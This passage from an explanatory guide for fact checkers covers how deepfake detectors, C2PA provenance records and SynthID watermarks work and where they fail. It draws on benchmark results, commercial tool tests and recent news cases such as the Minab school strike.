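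To measure how accurately software locates a forged passage, researchers divide the time that the predicted and actual passages share by the total time that either covers. If the forgery runs from 10.0 to 11.0 seconds and the software marks 10.2 to 11.2, the result is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67. That would pass a test requiring 0.5 but fail one requiring 0.75. *Next-Frame Feature Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* (2025) reports that earlier methods using both sound and picture did well at 0.5, but their scores dropped by nearly 40% at 0.75. In a fact check, an error of 0.2 seconds can be enough to miss the word "not".

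### Examining the soundtrack

A cloned voice can leave traces in the sound even if the picture is genuine. Audio detectors usually work on short pieces, so Chandra and colleagues cut their recordings into four-second segments. After they retrained three detectors on part of their collection, accuracy was still about 7% lower for languages other than English and 18% lower with music in the background. With music, the share of fakes that the detectors missed also rose by 26%. This is a serious weakness because people who make deepfakes often add music.

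The detectors did worst on silent segments, which contain no voice to analyze, so a checker should test the passages with speech rather than rely on one score for the whole soundtrack.

Finding no sign of a cloned voice doesn't show that the named person spoke. Jordan Peele's 2018 video of Barack Obama used AI to alter the picture, but the voice was Peele's own impression.

### Combining the scores

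The final step combines these results, and a simple average can hide a short forgery. Take a 64-second video from which a detector samples 32 frames, one every two seconds. Genuine frames score 0.1 and forged ones 0.9. If someone has altered four seconds, the forgery covers two of the samples:

average = (30 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) ÷ 32 = 0.15

With a cut-off of 0.5, the video passes as genuine. The table compares it with a real video in which one frame scores 0.9 by mistake.

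| How the software combines the scores | Four seconds forged | Real video with one bad frame |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 32 frames | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Highest single frame | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Highest average of two neighbouring samples | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The average score hardly separates the two videos, and the highest single-frame score doesn't separate them at all. Using the highest score also causes more false positives in long videos. If each genuine frame independently has a 1% chance of a high score, 32 frames have a 28% chance of producing at least one. Averaging over a short window works best here because a forgery usually lasts longer than a stray error. But a forgery that lasts only one second has a 50% chance of falling between the sampled frames, and no way of combining the scores can detect it if it does.

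Averaging across different tests causes the same problem. A lip-sync forgery may score 0.9 on the lip test but 0.1 each on the background and camera movement tests, which averages to 0.37. A journalist learns more from the separate scores and when each was high.

### Results on circulating and current fakes

Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly through social media and TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used by journalists. It contains 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Chandra and colleagues compared the detectors' AUC on this material with their results on the older test sets from their original publications:

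| Detector | Type | Older test sets | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detection scores fell by an average of 50% for video and 48% for audio, although the video scores in the table imply a fall of about 41%. The best commercial tool was 78% accurate on video. The best audio tool reached 89%, but that may be too high because, when the source of a recording was unclear, the labellers called it fake only if they could hear signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

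The detectors' accuracy fell by 31% on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. This is consistent with the averaging problem, since most video detectors assume that a forgery affects the whole video. The collection is now out of date, because it predates current video generators and excludes videos without realistic faces.

Commercial tools were still inconsistent a year later. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several on political deepfakes. AI or Not had an accuracy of 75% on video but an AUC of only 0.59. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the share of test videos that are fake, so the 75% doesn't reliably indicate how the tool would perform on other sets of videos.

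Performance also varies with the generator. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), a video classifier called TSM had an AUC of 0.72 on clips from Pika but 0.29 on clips from CausVid.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tests nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, on video from newer generators. The dataset contains 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 synthetic counterparts made with seven generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. All the clips are five seconds long and silent. The table compares the AUC of four of the detectors on DF26 and on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face forgeries.

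| Detector | What it examines | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Changes over time | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| PwTF-DVD | Changes over time | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| GenD-PE | Single frames | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Effort | Single frames | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The best detector overall analyzed single frames, so testing continuity gave no general advantage. Old training data explains much of the failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1 and from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine, but stayed at about 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Retraining on another generator, LTX 2.3, made the average result worse, so new examples help only if they share traces with the fakes being checked.

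Volunteers recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. Shykula and colleagues describe this as barely above chance, but people who couldn't tell the difference would have flagged only about 24% of the fakes. The volunteers did perform close to chance on clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real opening frame, catching 25.2% of them. Three of the detectors had an AUC of about 0.8 on those same clips. People caught 76.5% of the Grok Imagine fakes, while most of the detectors gave real clips more suspicious scores than those fakes. A person and a detector can therefore each catch fakes that the other misses.

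RA-Bench is closer to what fact checkers see in breaking news. Liang and colleagues used nine generators to make 16,056 fakes from the first frames of 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters. They tested seven conventional detectors at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips. Depending on the generator, the detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, about as many as flagging 5% of clips at random would catch.

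Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that is no longer current, did better, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. Its accuracy ranged from 74.5% on LTX clips to 54.3% on Seedance 2.0 clips. Human reviewers correctly labelled 60.3% of the fakes but also mislabelled 22.8% of the real clips as generated. For 633 of the fakes, all five reviewers who saw the clip thought it was real, and Gemini's balanced accuracy on these fell to about 55%.

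RA-Bench shows that a detector can score well for the wrong reason. On those 633 fakes and the matching real clips, two versions of Skyra, a language model trained to detect AI video, had balanced accuracies of 72.0% and 74.5%. When Liang and colleagues replaced the time printed beside each frame with a plain frame number, both fell to 53.7%. Skyra had relied largely on the timing rather than on what the frames showed, perhaps because real and generated clips had different frame rates.

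Neither DF26 nor RA-Bench includes sound. Some current generators produce speech along with the picture, and these tests don't measure whether comparing the speech with the picture would expose forged video.

### Compression, reposting and screen recording

Liang and colleagues also simulated how a video changes as it spreads. They took 150 of the real clips and their generated counterparts, recompressed them, and then halved their width and height, reduced them to eight frames a second or added a fake news badge. The table gives the average share of generated clips that the specially trained language models detected.

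| Version of the clips | Generated clips caught |
|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% |
| Recompressed | 29.9% |
| Recompressed, with a news badge | 14.0% |
| Recompressed and made smaller | 7.9% |
| All the changes together | 1.4% |

With all the changes applied, the models classified almost everything as real. The badge is the most worrying change because it covers little of the picture and alters nothing in the scene. A forger who adds a broadcaster's logo may fool the software as well as the audience. Conventional detectors performed close to chance even before the changes, which altered which of them did best. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark, from the company Sumsub, in which simple quality changes defeated most open-source detectors.

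Changes in frame rate can also cause errors in continuity tests. An app that converts a video from 24 to 30 frames a second may repeat every fourth frame, which can make the video look as if it was slowed down. At eight frames a second, the frames are 125 milliseconds apart, so the video may not show the lips closing for a quick "b".

A screen recording damages the picture much as a screenshot does, and it also samples the video at its own frame rate. If the phone records the sound through its microphone, room noise covers the soundtrack. Large faults, such as a bridge with a road where the railway should be, are still visible in the recording.

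Short clips contain less evidence. *Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes* reports that its model may struggle with very short videos because it needs frames from across the whole recording. A five-second clip may include only a dozen words, few of which require closed lips. A checker who finds a longer or sharper copy should rerun the tests on it.

### Matching a known face

Platforms have begun to offer public figures a different kind of tool that searches for their faces. TikTok announced the global launch of its likeness detection tool on 20 November 2026, ahead of elections in several European countries. According to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), politicians and account holders with many followers can use it to find and report AI-generated content that shows them without their consent. TikTok is making the tool available gradually.

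Users of TikTok's AI detection tool verify their identity through an outside company, receive notifications about suspicious videos or accounts, and can report them to TikTok's staff (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*). In an earlier US test, creators had to opt in, scan their faces live and pass an ID check, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes*.

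Face-matching software usually turns a face into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to the list for a reference picture. This identifies whose face a video shows, but not whether the video is real. A good deepfake of a senator should match her reference picture about as well as a genuine speech does. If a face matcher and a forgery detector both worked perfectly, they would give these results:

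| Video | Face matcher | Forgery detector |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech by an enrolled senator | Match | No forgery |
| Deepfake of the same senator | Match | Forgery |
| Deepfake of a soldier who has not enrolled | No match | Forgery |
| AI video of a collapsed bridge | No match | Forgery |

YouTube has a similar tool, which it opened to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* compares it to Content ID, the company's system for finding copyrighted material. The tool looks for AI-generated videos of an enrolled person, but YouTube's help page warns that the results may include real footage, such as clips from the person's own videos. It cannot identify people who have not enrolled, and it did not cover voices when YouTube wrote the page, so it would miss a cloned voice over unrelated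 pictures.

YouTube does not automatically remove a matched video. It allows parody and satire, and Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal.

These tools notify the person in the video, not the fact checker. That person usually knows whether they said the words and may have the original recording. But politicians have a reason to call embarrassing footage fake, so a journalist still has to check any report a politician makes. If the platform accepts a report quickly, it may remove the video before anyone has saved a copy.

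## Provenance records and watermarks

Forgery detectors look for traces that cameras and generators leave by accident. A camera maker or an AI company can also deliberately add information about a file's origin, either as a signed record stored with the picture or as a watermark hidden in the picture itself. A record can hold many details, but anyone can remove it. A watermark usually survives copying but may reveal little more than which company's AI tool someone used.

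### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed records. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records a few statements, called assertions, such as the time and that it captured the picture.

The camera also calculates a hash, a short number that depends on the whole file. A toy version for a picture with three pixels might be:

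hash = remainder of (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃) ÷ 97

The C2PA provenance standard uses a hash, a value computed from a file's data, to detect changes to the file. A simple hash could multiply each pixel's value by its position and add the results, so pixels of 10, 14 and 13 would give 77. If someone changes the 14 to 15, the result is 79. Other pixels that give 77 are easy to find, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result under SHA-256, one of the hash functions that C2PA uses. According to imgkey, an unofficial guide to the standard, the hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the provenance record, so adding the record does not change the hash.

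The camera then puts the hashes of all the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the package of assertions, claim and signature a "manifest". A time-stamp from an outside service lets people check years later that the signer's credentials were valid when the claim was signed.

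If the photographer crops the picture and exports it, the editing program adds a new manifest with a new hash and can keep the camera's manifest as part of the history. C2PA recommends making manifests only at significant events, such as creation or export, so one manifest may cover many small adjustments. The photographer can also remove an assertion, such as a location that would endanger someone. C2PA guidance requires the new manifest to show that something is missing.

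A viewer's software works backwards. It checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether anyone has revoked the signer's credentials, then the assertions, the earlier manifests and finally the picture. A forger who changes the flood photo has several options:

| What the forger does | What the software finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one pixel | The picture does not match its hash |
| Also replaces the hash of the picture | The assertion does not match the claim |
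| Also rewrites the claim | The signature is invalid |
| Signs the new claim with another key | A valid signature from a different signer |
| Deletes the record | No record |

Provenance records have two weak points. The software needs a way to decide which signers to trust, and imgkey explains that C2PA leaves this to a separate trust list. Anyone can also remove the record by taking a screenshot.

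### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the private key, usually the company that made the camera or software, signed it. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, describes how photographers can add proof of their own identity.

A camera's signature does not show that the scene was what it seemed. A camera will sign a photo of actors pretending to be injured or of a fake displayed on a screen, and every assertion in the photo's provenance record could still be true.

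Cameras can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III after a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed file containing an image from another source.

A signed record can help expose a false caption, which a forgery detector can't do. If the video of Venezuelans tearing down Maduro's posters had carried a trusted time-stamp from July 2024, fact checkers would have known that it didn't show events in January 2026. But a recent time-stamp doesn't prove that footage is recent, because people can sign an old video today.

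### How SynthID marks a picture

Some watermarking methods change how a model generates a picture, but Google's SynthID adds its image watermark after the picture is finished. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one network, the encoder, slightly changes the picture's pixels and another, the decoder, looks for those changes. The same encoder works with any generator, and one decoder can check pictures from all of them. The drawback is that the encoder has to alter a finished picture, while some methods that work during generation cause no loss of quality.

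Google trains the two networks together to minimise the average of:

loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

In this formula, x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder, and τ is a random change such as a crop or compression. The loss is high when the decoder gives the wrong answer. The condition on the right limits the visible difference, d, between the original and the marked picture. A larger limit, ε, would make the watermark easier to detect but also easier to see. To check how visible the watermark was, members of the team looked at both versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to guessing.

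Logos and other nearly uniform pictures are hard to watermark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues mention leaving them unmarked as an option, so a generator that normally adds SynthID may produce some files without it.

The watermark can also hold a message, which is 136 bits long in SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. Messages can distinguish companies that share the system, which is presumably how a checker can tell whose tool made a picture. In *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), Full Fact used SynthID to trace a fake photo of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools.

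### The statistical test

The decoder gives each picture a score. Gowal and colleagues compare this score with those of calibration pictures, n with the watermark and n without it, and calculate two p-values:

p(unmarked) = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

p(marked) = (1 + number of marked pictures that score no higher) ÷ (n + 1)

A small value means the score would be unusual for that kind of picture. The table shows how this could work with 9,999 calibration pictures of each kind and a cut-off of 0.001.

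| Unmarked pictures scoring at least as high | p(unmarked) | Marked pictures scoring no higher | p(marked) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0005 | 2,999 | 0.3 | Watermark found |
| 49 | 0.005 | 29 | 0.003 | No decision |
| 5,999 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0001 | No watermark found |

The option of making no decision is useful for badly damaged copies. The chance that a picture is unmarked depends partly on how common marked pictures are, so a p(unmarked) of 0.0005 does not mean a 0.05% chance that the picture is unmarked. The test assumes that new pictures resemble the calibration set. If phones begin to process photos in an unfamiliar way, the detector could flag more than 0.1% of unmarked ones. Google can respond by changing the calibration pictures without retraining the decoder.

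Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photos with 30 kinds of everyday change, including filters, crops and added text. They set the detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures on average under the strongest changes:

| Changes to the picture | SynthID-O | WAM, the next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Random strength, all kinds | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Greatest strength, all kinds | 99.72% | 83.37% |
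| Greatest strength, several changes combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These are Google's figures for watermarked pictures that the detector caught after ordinary changes, not attempts to defeat it. A forger can try to remove the watermark by having another AI model reconstruct the picture. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks slow and expensive.

Attackers may also want to put a watermark on a genuine photo to discredit it. SynthID ties its pattern to the particular picture, so the pattern is hard to copy to another one. But anyone can get a genuine watermark much more easily by opening the real photo in one of Google's AI tools, asking for a trivial edit and downloading the result. An earlier copy without the edit would expose the trick.

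### Which files have marks

By October 2026 Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 180 billion images and videos, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. Journalists and researchers could use an early version of the detector from May 2025, and on 7 October 2026 Google opened a free website to everyone. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented the site as a way to check for content from Google and its partners. The partners are OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Google says support for Apple is coming soon.

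OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and uses it alongside C2PA records. Its checking page looks for both. Meta has a separate checker for pictures from its Muse Image models, but as Constantin notes, Reuters found in July that it missed cropped versions of fakes made with Meta's own tools. A fact checker with a picture of unknown origin therefore has to try several websites, and many generators have no checking page.

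Most cameras still don't support C2PA. Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold models that do, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, add provenance records to photos taken with the built-in camera app. Many phones in use are older than the standard. Even when a camera adds a record, social platforms often remove it along with other metadata.

imgkey describes C2PA's partial remedy for platforms stripping records from files. A record can include a fingerprint of the picture's appearance or the identifier of a watermark, and software can use either to find the record again. Such a match allows for small changes, so it can't show that the copy is unaltered, and the checker still has to compare the copy with the original.

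The watermark's durability has already helped fact checkers. Snopes found the watermark in the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived after people screenshotted the picture and shared it across several platforms. A C2PA record would not have survived the first screenshot.

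### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require these marks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so. The duties apply from 2 August 2026, although EU negotiators agreed in May to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. The marking duty does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied.

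China has required visible labels and metadata labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators postponed to 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027 it will also bar large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data that meets recognised standards, which could make C2PA records more useful to fact checkers.

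These laws will probably lead to more marked files, but forgers can still edit a photo by hand or use their own computers to run a model that adds no mark.

### What each result means

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid camera record | The file is unchanged since that maker's camera signed it | Whether the scene was staged or on a screen, and whether the caption is true |
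| Valid record from an AI tool | The tool made or changed the picture | Whether the event happened |
| Record that fails the check | The file or record changed after signing | Whether the change was deceptive |
| Watermark found | Someone very probably used one of the covered AI tools | How much of the picture AI made |
| No watermark found | The covered tools are somewhat less likely | Whether someone used another tool or edited by hand |
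| No record and no watermark | Very little | Whether the picture is authentic |

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Take a hypothetical set of 100 viral pictures, of which 50 are real and 50 are AI-generated. Suppose 20 of the AI pictures come from tools that add SynthID, and the detector finds the watermark in 19 of them. That leaves 31 AI pictures and 50 real ones without a detected watermark. A checker who finds no watermark should therefore lower the estimated chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to about 38% (31 ÷ 81), which is still too high to call it real. A missing watermark could settle the question only if almost all AI-generated pictures carried one.

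The absence of a C2PA record is even less informative, because most genuine photos on social media have none either.

A watermark is stronger evidence when present, but it is evidence about the file, not about whether the accompanying claim is true. The fake Kerch Bridge video contained a SynthID watermark, yet its caption was largely accurate.

Checkers also need to get the result from the right tool. Before October, many people asked Google's Gemini chatbot to look for SynthID. The Intercept (2026) tried this in January with the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. Gemini at first reported signs that Google's AI had edited the image, but in a third test it reported that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini also gave contradictory results for the same video, apparently because it mixed up results within a chat.

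Sometimes the Gemini chatbot adds its own guess. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Gemini answered that Grimace had been added to a real photo, but the whole picture was AI-generated. The separate website should reduce such errors because it reports only whether it found the watermark.

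### Made or edited?

On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the website launched, Full Fact (2026) published an investigation by Sian Bayley into five images shared by politicians. Google's detector had labelled all five as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them denied it. Full Fact said the images appeared to be real, and Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The detector may have found a watermark in photos that no AI tool had touched. An assistant or an app may also have used AI to sharpen some of the photos without the politicians' knowledge, in which case those labels were right and the denials were honest. Google's update makes a detector fault more likely but does not prove that all five labels were wrong.

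The detector's error rate can't be calculated from five images without knowing how many genuine pictures it had passed. Even a very low rate can produce many errors. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. If half of those involved unmarked files and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would make more than 500 mistakes a day.

Even when it is correct, a "made or edited" result can cover very different images. Full Fact found SynthID in both the audio and the visuals of four fake videos that appeared to show Muslims praying in British streets, scenes that never took place. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* describes how someone edited real photos posted by another Reform UK MP, Lee Anderson, changing the ethnicity of his supporters and the words on a sign. Someone else might use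 AI only to remove a lamp post from a family photo. All of these could get the same result if they came from Google's tools.

When Google announced the first detector, it said the tool could highlight the parts of a file most likely to contain the watermark. This may help if someone has pasted a marked picture into an unmarked one. It helps less when an AI tool returns a whole edited photo, because the encoder can then mark the entire picture, including the parts a camera recorded.

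How much this matters depends on the pictures a checker starts with. If 50 of 1,000 photos from politicians' accounts are fabricated, and the detector finds a watermark in the same share of fakes as in the earlier example, it will flag 19 of them. If staff have also used AI for harmless touch-ups on 2% of the 950 genuine photos, and the detector flags all of those, that adds another 19, plus about one false positive among the rest. A flagged photo is then slightly more likely to be genuine than fabricated, even though the detector has reported a nonexistent watermark only about once.

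People can conclude much more from an AI-detection flag than it supports. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, describes a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. A detector that doesn't rely on watermarks rated the video as probably AI-generated, apparently because of a filter or light edit, and some social media users presented the result as proof that he was dead.

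A full C2PA history could resolve many of these cases, because it can include records of both the original capture and the later AI edit. Without that history, the checker has to ask for the original file and see what changed.

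## How reliable detection tools are on news images

Most of the benchmarks described so far test research software, but journalists and social media users are more likely to upload a picture to a commercial website and read off a percentage. NewsGuard and the New York Times both tested such services in early 2026, and neither found one that a fact checker could safely rely on alone.

### NewsGuard's test of five tools

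In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) gave five detectors 15 authentic images of the Iran war from Google Earth and news organisations such as Reuters and the Guardian. They then used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two edited versions of each image. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred parts of the background. The heavy edit changed what the image meant, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear facility or swapping flags.

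A score of 50% or more counted as flagging the image as AI-generated. The table shows how many images out of 15 each tool flagged.

| Tool | Authentic images | Light edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because NewsGuard published a count of nine but a rate of 73.33%, which would be 11.

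On the authentic images, the tools got 10 of 75 judgements wrong (13.3%). ScamAI made six of the mistakes and Hive and Sightengine made none, so the average doesn't describe any one tool well.

Fifteen images are too few for a precise error rate. A tool that wrongly flags 10% of real photos would have a 21% chance of making no mistakes on 15 of them. Hive gave the real video of Netanyahu in a café a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, so it does produce false alarms. ScamAI's six mistakes are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%. All the images also concerned one war, and NewsGuard used each company's free or cheapest model.

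Three of the companies attributed the errors to the pictures themselves. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, who runs AI or Not, also mentioned low image quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, said that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause false alarms, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these features. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean the tools are weakest on the kind of picture fact checkers most need to test.

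The companies measured their advertised accuracy on other images. AI or Not claims 98.9% on an academic dataset, which is consistent with one mistake in 15. ScamAI claims 95.3%, while noting that accuracy varies with the type of media. If it wrongly flagged only 4.7% of real images, it would make six or more mistakes out of 15 in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for its result, and war photographs are probably harder for it than the images the company tested.

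A tool that raises few false alarms can miss many edited images. Sightengine flagged none of the authentic images but missed ten of the 15 heavy edits. AI or Not was best at separating authentic images from heavy edits, with one mistake in 30 images, but it also flagged 13 of the 15 light edits.

Those 13 flags were correct in the sense that an AI tool had processed the files, but a user who took them to mean that the scenes never happened would be wrong. The companies differ in how much AI editing they flag. Ng said ScamAI will still classify a real image as manipulated if it detects an AI filter. David Lissmyr, Sightengine's founder, said its base model looks for images that are fully generated or heavily edited, and that other models from the company can flag lighter edits. A user who doesn't know this may think two tools' results conflict when the tools are checking for different things.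 At least one tool's result differed from the others' on 35 of the 45 images.

### The New York Times test

The New York Times tested a wider range of material in February 2026. *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes more than 1,000 scans of images, video, voices and music by over a dozen detectors and chatbots. If every tool scanned every file, the scans could cover fewer than 100 different files.

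Many of the tools quickly identified a ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as AI-generated. The picture had overly perfect lighting and an oddly rippling hand. ChatGPT did not identify it, although it had made the picture moments earlier. The tools had more difficulty with a generated picture of a seaside port, possibly because companies train some detectors mainly on faces, for use in security and fraud prevention.

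Few of the services could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results. Seven could check audio, and two of them, Sensity and Resemble.ai, detected AI voices and music even after heavy alteration.

In the Times's test, the tools did better on real images than on fakes. Most of the detectors classified the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong as real, and most missed the AI edits that the newspaper made to real photos. These results don't contradict NewsGuard's finding about false alarms, because the Times used different tools and pictures. Some tools detected NewsGuard's heavy edits more easily, perhaps because the chatbots that made them changed more of the file.

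Many of the companies replied that no detector will always be right, and several said they were about to release much better versions. The results therefore describe the tools as they were in February.

### How often a flag is right

A detector's error rates do not directly show how likely it is that a flagged picture is AI-generated. That also depends on how many of the pictures it checks are fakes:

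share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of pictures that are synthetic, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of real pictures that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 images, of which 150 are synthetic and 850 are real. A detector that catches 90% of the synthetic images flags 135 of them. If it also flags 13.3% of the real ones, it produces about 113 false alarms, so about 54% of its 248 flags are correct. An editor who rejected every flagged image would discard nearly as many real images as synthetic ones.

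If the detector wrongly flags only 1% of the real images and catches as many fakes as before, it produces about nine false alarms, and 94% of its flags are right.

These inputs are illustrative. The 15% is close to EDMO's figure for September 2026, but that figure is a share of fact-checking articles, not of images arriving in a newsroom. The 13.3% is NewsGuard's average for five different tools, and the 90% is an assumption. The table also applies the results that Yu and colleagues measured on WildAIGC-Bench, the collection of AI images that had circulated in the news, to the same mix of 1,000 images.

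| Detector | Synthetic images caught | Real images flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with NewsGuard's average | 90% | 13.3% | 135 | 113 | 54% |
| Illustration with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 135 | 9 | 94% |
| Average visual detector in WildAIGC-Bench | 27.6% | 11.6% | 41 | 99 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in WildAIGC-Bench | 60% | 1.6% | 90 | 14 | 87% |

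The share of images that are synthetic matters just as much. If only ten of the 1,000 images were synthetic, about 6% of the flags from the detector with a 13.3% false-positive rate would be correct, compared with about 48% from the detector with a 1% rate. If half were synthetic, 87% of even the worse detector's flags would be correct. A flag is therefore much more likely to be correct on a picture that a checker already has good reason to doubt than on one picked up in a routine scan.

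The lack of a flag can be even weaker evidence. In the example with the average visual detector, 109 of the 860 unflagged images would be synthetic, so passing the test lowers the chance that an image is synthetic only from 15% to about 13%.

The percentage that a detection website displays is the software's rating of one file, such as Hive's 96.9% for the Netanyahu video. That score would be a reliable probability only if about 97 of every 100 files with the same score, of the kind the user was checking, turned out to be fake. The score could not establish whether the video was authentic, but people confirmed that it was by comparing it with other images and videos of the same café.

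### Real graves and a fake funeral

False alarms can do serious harm when a picture is evidence of deaths. According to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed it was authentic.

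Two AI chatbots made the same mistake, calling a real photo of the cemetery fake. The Guardian reported on 17 March that Gemini and Grok had given people startlingly inaccurate answers about the war, including this one, and a forum user excerpted the article in *Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok are telling people a real photo* (2026). Both are general-purpose chatbots, so the case is weak evidence of how often dedicated detectors make such errors, although Gavilan treats it as a failure of detection software in *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*.

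People also shared a fake picture of the same tragedy, which showed people leaning over body bags, as a photo of parents burying the children. Full Fact rated the image fake but noted that the strike had reportedly happened and that satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around a school in Minab. Someone who saw only the fake rating and a chatbot's mistaken rejection of a photo of the graves could easily have concluded that nobody had died.

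Alimardani and Rigot argue that false accusations force victims to prove that their losses are real. People also make these accusations without using any software. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being AI-generated. They cited the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, and he spent hours arguing that he was a real person. Image generators often produce garbled text, but it is also common on cheap textiles.

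Missed fakes also do harm, so a newsroom can't simply choose the detector that flags the fewest images. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, describe how AI-generated images of the war fooled international news organisations, including their employer, the German broadcaster DW. The suspect images came from a news agency, SalamPix. Editors usually trust agency pictures, so they may have checked these less carefully than they would a stranger's post.

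### The French riots

In October 2026, protests in France over living costs led to widespread rioting and looting. One picture shared at the time appeared to show an elderly Paris couple standing in their underwear near masked rioters who had supposedly robbed them. An Israeli account posted it on X on 17 October and flagged it as AI content, according to Summers in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*. Other people then shared it without saying it was AI content, and an account named WarMonitor3 called it a photo of police helping the couple.

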